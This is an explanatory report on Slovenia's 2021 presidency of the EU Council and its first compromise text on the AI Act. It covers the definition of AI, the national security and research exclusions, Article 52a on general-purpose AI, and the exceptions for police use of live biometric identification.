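# Slovenia's 2021 presidency of the EU Council and the negotiations on the AI Act

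## The Commission's proposal and Slovenia's six months in the chair

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it became law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Before it could become law, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt laws, had to agree on the wording. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency, which means chairing most of its meetings for six months. Slovenia held the presidency from 1 July to 31 December 2021. In those months national officials went through the whole proposal for the first time, and at the end of November Slovenia circulated the first redraft of the opening articles.

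### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission presented its proposal as the "first-ever legal framework on AI" in the press release *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). Under the proposal, the legal duties that apply to a system depend mainly on its use. The system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, is therefore important. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

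The Commission proposed banning four practices. The first two were systems that manipulate people subliminally in ways likely to harm them, and systems that do similar harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. The third ban would stop public authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness and then treating them badly without good reason. The fourth covered police use of live remote biometric identification in public places, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other traits with a database. It had exceptions, including searches for missing children.

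The next category below the banned systems was high-risk systems, which the law would allow on conditions. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, or because Annex III listed its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Its provider would have to meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight, and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The Council's press office, in a briefing republished by IEU Monitoring (2021), also mentioned an EU-wide database of stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Commission would run.

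Lighter transparency duties applied to systems that interact with people, detect emotions or categorise people by their biometric data, or generate or manipulate images, sound or video. All other systems carried no new duties, though their providers could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

Slovakia objected to the treatment of that last group in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of written comments from 17 member states. The Slovak government argued that because the regulation fully harmonises the rules, any use of AI that it neither bans nor restricts will automatically count as lawful and proportionate. The government also thought that a law modelled on product safety rules and reliant on technical standards written by private bodies protected fundamental rights less well than it protected safety. The line between "high-risk" and "the rest" therefore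 mattered to governments both because it determined what companies had to do and because it could limit what each state might still forbid at home.

### What a presidency can and cannot do

The formal role of a Council presidency is only to chair meetings. Häge (2019) explains in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that member states have over time given it procedural powers over the Council's agenda and the brokering of agreements, which a government can in principle use for its own ends.

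A proposal like the AI Act starts in a working party of national officials, in this case the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (the telecoms working party). It then goes to the member states' ambassadors to the EU, who meet as the Committee of Permanent Representatives, or Coreper. The ambassadors settle what they can and send the file to the telecoms ministers. Slovenia chaired at all three levels. Ministers decide on such a law by qualified majority, which takes 55% of the member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Their agreed position ahead of negotiations with the Parliament is called a general approach. They reached one on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, almost a year after Slovenia's presidency ended.

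A presidency therefore cannot impose anything. Its main instrument is the compromise text, a redraft meant to bring governments closer together. The text does not bind them, and the next presidency may rewrite any of it. But the presidency does choose among contradictory comments when it drafts, and its calendar determines which articles get attention first. The custom of acting as an "honest broker", who puts the national interest aside, restrains this power. The Council of the EU's public explainer repeats a comparison of the presidency to a dinner host whose guests should be able to disagree at table and leave on good terms.

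Most of any presidency's programme follows an "inherited" agenda of files already before the Council or about to arrive from the Commission, according to EUSTRAT's *How EU Council pandemic-trio-presidency fosters artificial intelligence* (2021). Slovenia shared an eighteen-month programme with Germany and Portugal, which chaired the Council before it, and in that programme the three states had already promised to follow up the Commission's earlier white paper on AI. The Commission then proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so any state chairing the Council in the second half of that year would have had to deal with it.

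### Slovenia's priorities and Portugal's groundwork

Slovenia chose to give the AI Act a good deal of weight. Boštjan Koritnik, the minister for public administration, was in charge of the file and chaired the meetings of telecoms ministers. On 4 June 2021 he told his colleagues in Luxembourg that digitisation, AI and cybersecurity would be at the top of the presidency's list. On AI, the presidency would focus on moving the negotiations forward, because the act would define AI formally and limit the risks of its wider use, according to the Slovenian government's *Minister Boštjan Koritnik presents priorities of Slovenian Presidency*. In July he and the economy minister, Zdravko Počivalšek, took the same message to the Parliament's internal market committee. Koritnik argued there that AI would reach into most of the economy and the public sector, and that everyone affected should know their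 rights and obligations, according to the Slovenian government's *Minister Koritnik presents the priorities of the Presidency* (2021).

National pride was also a motive. Koritnik said in September that Slovenia had been doing AI research for more than 40 years, and the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana houses an international AI research centre under the auspices of UNESCO. The Slovenian government's *Minister Koritnik presents the priorities of the Slovenian Presidency* (2021) recounts that he had promoted the centre to a senior Council official in Brussels in May. These publicity statements explain why Slovenia wanted to be seen working on the law, but include little about what it wanted in any particular article.

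The telecoms working party had begun work on the proposal under Portuguese chairmanship, meeting five times between 22 April and 9 June 2021. Portugal also held a workshop on the law's basic design on 8 June. The working party examined the Commission's impact assessment, the requirements for high-risk systems, the transparency duties, the definition of AI and part of the article on scope. It had not yet gone through the bans or the high-risk list. In its progress report of 18 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021), the Portuguese presidency reported general support for the aims but "only very limited written input". Most delegations said they needed time to form a national position. Some already feared that the definition of AI was too broad, and several asked for a workshop where their experts could question the Commission's.

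### The calendar, July to November

Slovenia held five such workshops in addition to the regular meetings. Most of the dates below come from its progress report of 22 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which has the same title as the Portuguese report.

| Forum | Dates in 2021 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms working party | 6 July; 7 and 21 September; 5, 12 and 26 October; 9 and 16 November | The Commission presents the whole text, delegations give first reactions |
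| Online workshops | 15 July; 31 August; 20 and 27 September; 7 October | Longer question-and-answer sessions on the same articles |
| Conference "From Ambition to Action" | 14–15 September | Public debate |
| Justice and home affairs workshop | 30 September | Effects on police and courts |
| Telecoms ministers, by video | 14 October | Political guidance |
| Telecoms working party | 30 November | Slovenia presents its redraft |

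The working party moved quickly. Its 6 July meeting was scheduled for only a morning and was to begin with a presentation of the Commission's work programme, according to the Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2021). By 5 October it was on Articles 24 to 39, and a week later it was on Article 40 onwards. The notices also specify a "1+0" format, meaning one seat per delegation. This probably made the online workshops more useful, because specialists from the national capitals could join them directly.

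The workshop of 30 September came about because interior ministers had asked in June and July for a closer look at how the law would affect policing. The Council of the EU's *The proposed AI Regulation* (2021) lists, over several pages, the questions the presidency collected from their governments in advance. The questions are often very practical. Governments asked which police force counts as the provider when one retrains software that another built, whether a tool that never leaves the police station needs the CE mark (the label that shows a product meets EU rules), and whether the small European firms that build such tools to order could still update them. Justice ministers, who had met informally in Ljubljana on 16 July, backed the initiative in general, but several had doubts about how the Commission separated high-risk from other uses in the courts. The presidency took that point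 to a committee of senior justice officials in the Council of the EU's *Justice aspects of Artificial intelligence* (2021). The telecoms working party kept the file throughout, so officials responsible for digital markets were drafting rules for police forces and courts that answered to other ministries.

Koritnik's ministry and the Commission ran the September conference at Brdo pri Kranju and online, with speakers from governments, business, universities and civil society. "We are entering somewhat uncharted territory", Koritnik said in his opening address, quoted in the Slovenian government's *Slovenia and EU on the path to the safe use of AI* (2021). He argued that only a wide and open discussion could show what different choices would lead to. The conference's influence on the text is hard to find. The presidency's progress report lists the Council's work on the proposal meeting by meeting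 but does not mention the conference.

### The ministers' debate of 14 October

Telecoms ministers then had their first thorough debate on the proposal, in a videoconference devoted to it. The Council's page and the list of participants give the date as 14 October, although the presidency's later papers give it as 15 October. The meeting was informal, so ministers could give guidance but not take decisions. Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton attended for the Commission. A few governments, including the Dutch caretaker government, sent officials in place of ministers.

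Ministers clearly supported a single law for all sectors, centred on people and with rules graded by risk. Koritnik compared its possible reach to that of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which many countries outside Europe have copied. Ministers' support may have been slightly weaker than it appeared, because two of the five sets of questions the presidency had sent them beforehand opened with "Do you agree", and few governments would have denied the need for trustworthy AI.

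According to the Council of the EU's *Informal video conference of telecommunications ministers, 14 October 2021* (2021), ministers wanted further work on the law's scope, its key definitions and law enforcement, and some asked for consistency with other EU legislation. The presidency added in its progress report that ministers wanted precise and technically feasible requirements for high-risk systems.

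The presidency asked ministers what they thought of the proposal's support measures for small firms, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. Ministers liked the sandboxes. They also wanted a light governance structure, special help for small firms in complying, and as little administrative and financial burden as possible, above all for small firms and start-ups. By late November the presidency had noted that large companies could absorb the costs of compliance but smaller ones might not be able to, and that the proposed fines might be excessive for smaller companies. It listed these concerns as outstanding issues. The redraft helped small firms mainly indirectly, by trying to keep ordinary software out of the law.

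### How the compromise text came about

In the first half of October the presidency asked delegations for written comments and drafting suggestions on Articles 1 to 29. Its progress report dates the request to 5 October, while the cover note to its redraft dates it to 12 October. The deadline was 26 October, so governments had at most three weeks to respond on the densest part of the law.

Slovakia wrote that the short deadline and the number of articles had kept it from proposing any wording. Denmark called its remarks preliminary and concentrated on scope and the definition of AI, reasoning that agreement on the rest depended on them. The Netherlands urged the presidency to put thoroughness and quality before speed. The Czech government still doubted that the EU needed one law for all sectors.

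The presidency counted replies from 18 member states, but the Council of the EU's two tables of comments, both titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) and dated 18 November, list 19. The first table covers 17 states, and the second adds Hungary and Ireland. Germany, the largest member state and then between governments, appears in neither. At least eight governments had therefore submitted no written comments when Slovenia drafted its text.

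That text went out on 29 November, again as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It covers Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, with a few related changes later in the text. The presidency explained in the cover note that Articles 8 to 22 had to wait "due to time constraints". The first seven articles settle which systems the law covers, which practices it bans and which systems count as high-risk. The articles after them contain the law's main obligations, those on providers of high-risk systems. Slovenia left these unchanged, although many delegations had called them vague and some of them too strict. Time was so short that the presidency described the redraft to ministers in its progress report a week before delegations received it.

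No change in this text is, by itself, evidence of Slovenia's national position. For instance, the redraft excludes national security from the law, as both France and the Netherlands had requested in October. Slovenia submitted no comments of its own while it held the chair. It appears among the commenting states in February 2022, during the French presidency, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022).

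The national view and the presidency's text do agree on one point, the definition of AI. In October 2022 the Slovenian government circulated an informal position paper, *Slovenia non-paper on AI system definition*, defending the wording on "learning, modelling and reasoning" from the Slovenian and French drafts. It said it had favoured a similar definition from the beginning. The officials in the chair may have written their own government's preference into the text, or other states may have asked for something close to it. The public record does not show which, because the Council deleted passages from the comment tables before releasing them, including some next to the definition of AI.

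## Which systems the law would cover: the definition, the exclusions and general-purpose AI

Every duty in the AI Act depends on the definition of "AI system". If a program does not meet that definition, its maker has no duties under the law, even if the program is used to decide who receives a pension.

The Commission's proposal defined AI systems broadly. It covered any software that was developed with at least one technique from Annex I and could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Annex I had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, including expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists; and statistical approaches, together with Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation.

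At least 12 of the 19 governments that sent written comments thought this definition of AI was too broad or too vague. Austria warned in the Council of the EU's main table of comments that it would classify almost any modern software code as AI. Belgium pointed out that randomised medical trials also count as "statistical approaches". Portugal found the drafting circular because the article defined artificial intelligence as whatever used the "artificial intelligence techniques" listed in the annex. Slovakia asked for one practical example of a true AI system built only with the annex's statistical methods. Ireland, in the Council's supplementary table, feared a disproportionate burden on ordinary automated processes.

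### Slovenia's three-part test

The presidency replaced the Commission's definition with three conditions. Under the Council of the EU's compromise text of 29 November, an AI system:

1. receives data and inputs from machines, people or both;
2. infers how to achieve objectives that people have set, "using learning, reasoning or modelling" carried out with techniques from Annex I;
3. generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings.

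The presidency said it aimed to improve legal clarity and, in particular, to exclude "more traditional software systems" that people do not normally regard as AI. It also added the term "generative AI systems" to the definition, a year before ChatGPT made the term familiar.

Some of the wording can be traced to earlier sources. The phrase about machine and human inputs matches the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which Portugal had quoted in its comments. The three verbs match a remark by Spain, which described the three entries of Annex I as "Learning, Reasoning and Modelling". If the presidency meant the verbs in Spain's sense, they exclude nothing, because each renames an entry already in the annex, and only the word "infers" could keep ordinary software out.

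A benefits office might use a program that pays a fixed sum to every parent who earns less than a certain amount, following steps that a programmer has written out from the statute. A regulator could argue that this is AI under the Commission's wording, because the program applies rules to facts and Annex I lists knowledge bases and deductive engines. It probably is not AI under Slovenia's wording. The program takes in data and produces a decision, but the programmer has already worked out how to reach the objective.

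A bank's trained credit model, by contrast, is an AI system under both texts, because it learns how to reach the objective rather than following a formula written by hand. The bank gives an algorithm its records of past loans, and the algorithm finds the combination of income, age, debts and other factors that best predicts who will default.

### Did Annex I undercut the aim?

The definition treats these two cases as the presidency intended, but not slightly different versions of them. If the benefits office bought an expert system, the software would store the same statutory rules in a knowledge base and use an inference engine to work out which of them apply to each parent. Every family would receive the same benefits as before, but the law would probably cover the software because it "reasons" with a technique from Annex I. The bank could have a similar problem if it used logistic regression,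 a standard statistical formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Czech government wanted such regressions excluded, but the redraft seems to cover them if fitting a formula to data counts as "modelling".

France suggested deleting the logic-based entry altogether, or at least for products that EU law already regulated. Denmark and Estonia thought the logic-based and statistical entries too broad. The presidency's redraft still kept the Commission's list word for word, although the Council of the EU's progress report of 22 November told ministers that the presidency had "refined" the annex. The presidency did limit Article 4 so that the Commission could update the annex only within the definition.

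Commentators therefore disagreed about whether Slovenia had narrowed anything. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act*, noted that the annex was unchanged and thought a reader could still take the definition to cover everything. They also saw no reason to drop the word "software". Gianclaudio Malgieri and Vincenzo Tiani had treated the definition as narrower in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, published on 6 December 2021 at the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They thought the change could bring developers more clarity and fewer burdens, but could also open gaps in protection. The more cautious reading by Kazim and colleagues fits the text better. A maker of simple software could make a good case from the word "infers" that it was outside the law, but a regulator had a good counterargument in the annex.

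Two campaign groups thought the aim was wrong. Access Now's *EU policy makers* (2021), a joint statement with AlgorithmWatch, responded to reports of the Council's plans six days before the redraft. The groups argued that authorities already use fairly simple programs to manage welfare payments, and companies use them to judge creditworthiness. They wrote that a system's effect on people is what counts, not the technology behind it. They added that a law covering only advanced methods would reward developers for avoiding those methods.

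The structure of the Commission's proposal supports their case. A broad definition adds few duties for makers of harmless software, because most duties apply only to uses on the high-risk list. A statistical forecast of ice-cream sales could count as AI and still carry no obligations. The benefits calculator's use is on the list, so whether its maker must document and test it depends only on whether it meets the definition. The Dutch government replied that the high-risk areas were also broad, and that together with a broad definition they would cover systems that posed little risk to anyone's rights.

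### National security and research

The Commission had excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Slovenia also excluded national security, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves it to each member state alone.

The Commission thought the addition unnecessary because, according to France's comments, it regarded national security as outside the regulation by nature. France reported a fear that the EU's Court of Justice would disagree unless the text explicitly excluded it, and Sweden cited recent judgments in which the Court had not treated the treaty article as enough on its own. Malta, by contrast, wanted even military systems covered, with exemptions only after public consultation and a human rights impact assessment.

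Governments that favoured the exclusion disagreed about how broad it should be. Latvia, Estonia and Belgium proposed almost the same wording as the presidency adopted, "exclusively for military or national security purposes". Denmark and Sweden wanted to exclude national security work whoever carried it out, and Sweden warned that developers make very few systems solely for that purpose. A security service might, for example, buy face-matching software that the maker also sells to shops. Even if the service uses its copy only for national security, the maker did not develop the product only for that purpose. The Slovenian wording does not settle whether the maker must comply with the law for the copy it sells to the service. The Czech government had raised this problem of agencies buying on the open market.

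Kazim and colleagues objected that "national security" is extremely vague and that each government would decide what it meant, so the same system could be regulated in one country and exempt in another. They feared that some states would use the exemption for mass surveillance. Malgieri and Tiani worried that engineers building a biometric system for a security service would not have to consider the law's safeguards from the start, and that errors may become more likely once the system is in use. The treaties limit what any EU law can do here, and neither objection changes that. But both are reasons to define "national security" more tightly, which the redraft did not do.

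The research exclusion has two parts. Article 2(6) takes out systems, and their outputs, that someone has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(7) protects research on AI more generally, up to the point where it leads to a system on the market or in service. A psychology department could thus build an emotion-recognition program for its own experiments without complying. If a laboratory buys an ordinary commercial system and uses it in a study, that system stays inside the law, as recital 12a makes clear. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They guide interpretation but do not create duties.)

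The presidency justified the research exclusion on the grounds of scientific freedom. The Czech, Belgian, Swedish and Spanish governments had all asked for something like it, because the Commission had dealt with research only in a recital. Kazim and colleagues welcomed the change but expected some developers to present commercial work as research. Malgieri and Tiani thought that research itself could do harm, for instance by testing biometric categories with no scientific basis. They suggested giving researchers easier access to regulatory sandboxes instead. The redraft addresses these concerns only with a sentence in recital 12a that all research should follow recognised ethical standards.

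### General-purpose systems and Article 52a

The Commission's proposal had no rule for systems with many uses. Classification depended on the provider's intended purpose, and the provider of a large language model may not have a particular one. In October 2021, Estonia asked whether a system such as GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT, was high-risk if customers could use it for a listed purpose without modification. It proposed replacing "intended purpose" with "foreseeable use", which would have put responsibility on the model's developer. Spain proposed defining a general-purpose system as one whose purpose is set only "upon its deployment". It argued that nobody could foresee every misuse of a model on which countless other providers would build.

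Slovenia's answer was much closer to Spain's. The new Article 52a works in four steps:

- Selling or using a general-purpose system does not "by themselves only" bring it under the regulation.
- Anyone who sells such a system under their own name, or uses it, for a purpose that the law covers becomes the provider.
- The same goes for anyone who builds one into a system with such a purpose, whether or not they modify it.
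- It makes no difference whether the general-purpose system is open source.

A matching change to Article 3(12) states that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose in the legal sense. The articles do not define these systems, but Recital 70a describes them as able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation, question answering, image and speech recognition, and audio and video generation.

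The progress report to ministers of 22 November had been less explicit. It described cases where a general-purpose system becomes part of another product and the system's developer has little or no influence over whether that product complies. It then explained that whoever specifies a purpose for the system would count as the provider. It did not say that the original developer would have no obligations. The presidency stated that plainly only in the cover note a week later. The report also listed the division of responsibilities between companies as an open issue, although the redraft had already divided them for general-purpose AI.

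### Who owes what for a CV-screening tool

Suppose a small firm sells employers a tool that ranks job applications. The tool sends each CV, with instructions on how to score it, to a large language model that another company runs. Recruitment is on the high-risk list.

Under Article 52a, the model company has no duties. The small firm is the provider and has all of a provider's duties. It must manage risks, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, assess the tool's conformity and register it in the EU database. The employer is the user and must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs. If the employer instead ranks applicants directly with the general-purpose model, it becomes the provider, because Article 52a also covers a person who "uses" such a system.

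The firm can test a good deal from outside, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. But it may be unable to check why the scores differ. The Commission's Article 10, which Slovenia did not change, required the data used to train a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The firm did not choose the model's training data and may never see it. If the model company changes the model, earlier test results may no longer hold. Under Recital 70a, developers of general-purpose systems should cooperate "as appropriate", but the firm could not enforce a recital.

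### The case for the exemption and the case against

One argument for the exemption is that risk depends heavily on use. Finland observed that much the same image recognition can pick out members of an ethnic minority or help a car tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. Kazim and colleagues welcomed the exemption because they found it hard to see how anyone could assess a system's impact without knowing its use. Portugal was concerned that a broad notion of "provider" might burden the many volunteers who contribute to open-source software with duties meant for companies.

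One objection to the exemption is that customers cannot control how a developer trained its model, just as the developer cannot control what they do with it. Kazim and colleagues welcomed the exemption but noted that many AI systems merely derive from general-purpose ones, so the original developer may be the most efficient place to regulate. One correction there would reach every product built on the model. They also thought the term "general-purpose AI" was so loose that makers of deepfake software might claim it. Malgieri and Tiani noted that many of the exempt systems came from big technology companies. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the presidency's concern for small businesses, since the smallest company in the example above has the heaviest duties.

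The exemption was half right about how to divide responsibility. The CV firm should answer for choosing to rank people with a language model, but only the model company can answer for the model's training, and Article 52a imposed no obligations on it.

The public record, with its deleted passages, does not show who first asked for the article. Of the published comments, Spain's came closest to doing so. The documented lobbying came later. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* describes an October 2022 paper that the United States sent to the Commission and to selected officials in some EU capitals, pressing for a narrower definition of AI and a broader general-purpose exemption. In the paper itself, *US non paper on AI Act* (2022), American officials also complained that undefined terms such as "output" let the law reach far beyond Europe. Slovenia's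 text was almost a year old by then, so the paper shows that the United States wanted to widen the exemption, but not who inspired it.

### What became of these rules

In June 2022, the Czech Presidency's *Options Paper* (2022) recorded that a large number of member states still found Slovenia's definition too broad and ambiguous. The general approach of December 2022 went further than Slovenia had. It removed the annex of techniques, dropped the entry on statistical approaches, and kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition itself.

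The final law's definition lists no techniques. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The definition keeps Slovenia's "infers" as a central element but drops "learning, reasoning or modelling". Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. The benefits calculator is therefore not covered, while the trained credit model generally is. Logistic regression is harder to classify, because the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place some uses of it outside the definition.

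The final law kept both exclusions but set clearer limits. It exempts a system "where and in so far as" someone supplies or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body is involved. This largely settles the case of the face-matching software, since the law covers the shops' use of it but exempts the security service's. The research exclusion is close to Slovenia's, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions before a system goes on sale.

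The French presidency deleted Article 52a in May 2022, less than six months after it was introduced, to share duties more fairly along the chain of suppliers. Under the French draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a general-purpose system that customers might use for high-risk purposes had to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on data, documentation and accuracy. Its provider also had to give other providers the information they needed to comply. The text exempted small and medium-sized companies, as well as any provider that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The draft also specified that the bans and transparency duties still applied, which Slovenia's wording had left in doubt.

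The general approach kept France's principle but postponed its effect until the Commission had decided, after consultation and an impact assessment, how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. Ministers agreed this six days after ChatGPT was released. In the negotiations that followed, the Parliament pressed for direct duties on the developers of large models, and the final law contains them.

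| Who | Slovenia, November 2021 | France, May 2022 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | No duties; a recital encourages cooperation | Most high-risk requirements, and information for other providers, unless exempt | Documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| CV-screening firm | All duties of a high-risk provider | The same | The same |
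| Employer | Duties of a user | The same | Duties of a "deployer" |

The final law keeps the part of Article 52a under which anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes a provider, so the CV firm is still one. But the firm gains a legal right to information. The model company must describe the type and origin of its training data and how it selected them, though it need not hand over the data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group.

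These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that put their models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

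## Banned practices and police use of biometric identification

Article 5 of the Commission's proposal contained four bans, and only the one on live biometric identification by police had exceptions. Slovenia's redraft of November 2021 widened those exceptions but also extended the bans on social scoring and on exploiting vulnerable people.

### The Commission's police ban and its exceptions

In *AI Act proposal*, the Commission official Kilian Gross (2021) told the telecoms working party in September that the police ban applied only if five conditions were all met. The system had to be used for law enforcement. It had to pick one person out of many, so the ban did not cover a gate that compares a traveller's face with their own passport. It also had to work at a distance, in real time, and in a physical place open to the public. Stations, shops and cinemas normally counted as open to the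 public, even if visitors needed a ticket.

A camera network that checks every face in a town square against a police database meets all five conditions for the ban. Police who identify offenders from recorded footage, as they did after the G20 summit in Hamburg, do not break the ban, because the identification is not live. The Danish football club Brøndby, which scans faces outside its stadium to find barred fans, does not break it either, because the club is not enforcing criminal law. Gross explained that both uses would instead be high-risk.

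The Commission's wording, collected in *Facial Recognition-Related Provisions in the Draft AI Regulation* (2021), allowed police to use live identification where it was "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
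- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting the perpetrator or suspect of a serious crime. The crime had to be on the list of 32 offence types used for European arrest warrants and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A judge or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use in advance, although in urgent cases police could start first and seek approval during or after the use. The exceptions also took effect only through national law, and each member state could adopt all three, some or none.

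### The case for the police

Interior ministries were uneasy about the ban before Slovenia took over the presidency. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council of the European Union paper dated 31 May 2021, the Portuguese presidency questioned whether it was proportionate to stop police from using live identification when others could use it under the exceptions in the GDPR. It warned against limiting police technology before the effects of the limits were known, and added that criminals "do not follow any type of restrictions". It also suggested a separate impact assessment for policing and justice.

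Slovenia held the workshop of 30 September in response to the interior ministers' requests in June and July. According to the Council of the EU's progress report, experts there discussed live identification, along with the definition of AI and the law's effect on the cost and supply of police tools.

In the Council of the EU's list of questions sent in beforehand, governments asked whether the ban's three exceptions were realistic, and whether a private company looking for a kidnapped child might have more freedom under the GDPR than the police would have under the AI Act. They also asked whether police in security-sensitive places, such as parts of airports, should be limited to the listed purposes, and whether a judge had to consider limits on time, place and persons or only whether the use was necessary and proportionate.

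The presidency circulated its account of the meeting, the Council of the European Union's *Report on the JHA/law enforcement online workshop on the proposed AI Act* (2021), a month before the redraft. The redraft partly accommodated the interior ministries. It allowed police to use biometric identification for more purposes, but kept the limits on time, place and persons and made no special rule for airports.

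### Slovenia's changes, clause by clause

The Council of the EU's compromise text refers to the use of biometric identification systems "by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf", and it adds the same phrase to the definition of law enforcement. The presidency said this clarified that others could use these systems for the police. The phrase lets a contractor rely on the exceptions to the ban, but it also makes the contractor subject to the ban.

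Slovenia widened the second exception to cover threats to critical infrastructure and to health. The redraft defines critical infrastructure as anything necessary for a service essential to "vital societal functions or economic activities". Police could therefore scan a crowd to protect a power station or a railway line even if nobody's life was at risk. "Health" is harder to interpret. The exception already covered a planned poisoning as a threat to physical safety, so the word must add something else, perhaps a person who breaks quarantine during a pandemic.

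Slovenia also appears to have removed the word "imminent". It added an "and" between "specific" and "substantial", which makes sense only if "imminent" no longer followed, and the Council's general approach a year later used the phrase "specific and substantial threat". This deletion may matter more than the new categories, because a threat that need not be imminent can last for months.

Slovenia added convicts to the third exception, which already covered perpetrators and suspects. This probably had little practical effect, since a person convicted of a crime is normally its perpetrator, but it made clear that police could use live identification to enforce a sentence as well as to solve a crime.

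The redraft made the rule on urgent use stricter. Police could still start using the system without a judge's permission, but they had to request permission "without undue delay" while it was running, and stop at once if the judge refused. Malgieri and Tiani noted that police could no longer wait until afterwards to ask. But the redraft set no deadline in hours and did not require police to delete matches made before a refusal.

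Before the workshop, governments had asked whether the ban applied to national security services. The redraft excluded national security, which largely settled the question, but Malgieri and Tiani objected that this removed some biometric systems from an already narrow ban.

### An escaped convict at a railway station

Police looking for a murderer who has escaped from prison might hire a private security firm to use live facial recognition at a railway station. The firm's cameras would compare every passing face with his photograph.

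Under the Commission's text, the ban might not apply to the security firm. It covered "law enforcement", which the text defined as activities carried out by law enforcement authorities, and a security firm is not such an authority unless national law gives it public powers. On that reading, the firm would not need a judge's approval, although data protection law and the high-risk rules would still apply. A court could also decide that the police were the real user because the firm worked under their authority. The ban would then apply, but so would the third exception, because the escaped man is the perpetrator of a listed crime.

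Slovenia's text removes this uncertainty. The firm acts on behalf of the police, so the ban applies. The exception now mentions convicts, so a judge can approve the search if national law allows such searches and the request limits the time, place and people sought. If the police learn that the man's train arrives in ten minutes, the firm can start scanning while officers contact the judge.

The result would be different for an escaped shoplifter, because ordinary theft is not on the arrest-warrant list. The system scans all the other passengers regardless of who the convict is.

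### The objections

The fullest criticism of the police exceptions came before the redraft, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for a general ban on AI that recognises faces, gait, voices or other human features in public places, whoever uses it. *EDPS and EDPB's Joint Opinion on European Commission AI Act Proposals* quotes the heads of the two bodies, Andrea Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning of "the end of anonymity in those places".

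The EDPB and EDPS rejected the distinction between live and later identification. They argued that a system can identify thousands of people in a few hours, and that police who identify protesters from recordings can deter people from protesting too. They also thought private security cameras were as intrusive as police ones. Their most serious argument was that there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running a system continuously.

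The Commission's text partly addressed this last argument by requiring a judge to approve each use and by requiring limits on that use. Slovenia kept those safeguards. But a large city probably always has someone wanted for one of 32 types of crime, and the redraft gave police further grounds for seeking approval. Police can also apply repeatedly on the basis of the same threat if it need not be imminent.

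The Portuguese presidency and the data protection authorities both pointed out that a private company could sometimes use live identification where the police could not. The presidency treated this as a reason to reconsider the police ban, while the authorities wanted to ban private use as well. Private users are less free than this comparison suggests, because the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless one of its exceptions applies. Slovenia added a reminder of this rule to recital 24. A false match may also have more serious consequences when the police, rather than a private company, are using the system, because the police can arrest people.

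Statewatch, a civil liberties group that publishes internal EU documents, reported on the redraft the day it went out. It highlighted the phrase about others acting for the police and the longer list of purposes, and noted that both matched earlier comments in the Council. The group had warned in May that the Council was preparing to weaken the proposal's safeguards, and it was right about the purposes. It also quoted the presidency's statement that the authorisation process had been "extended". That statement is misleading for urgent cases, where the redraft was stricter than the proposal. Statewatch's *Justice sector and high-risk systems* states that some of the negotiating papers are public because the group requested them.

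Other groups thought the original proposal was too weak. Fair Trials (2022), which works on criminal justice, wrote that it did not go "nearly far enough" to prevent harmful uses. The group was concerned not only about facial recognition but also about other systems, including those that influence detention and sentencing, and argued that they reproduce discrimination by race, nationality and socio-economic status. None of Slovenia's changes to the police exceptions addressed that problem.

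### Social scoring and vulnerable people

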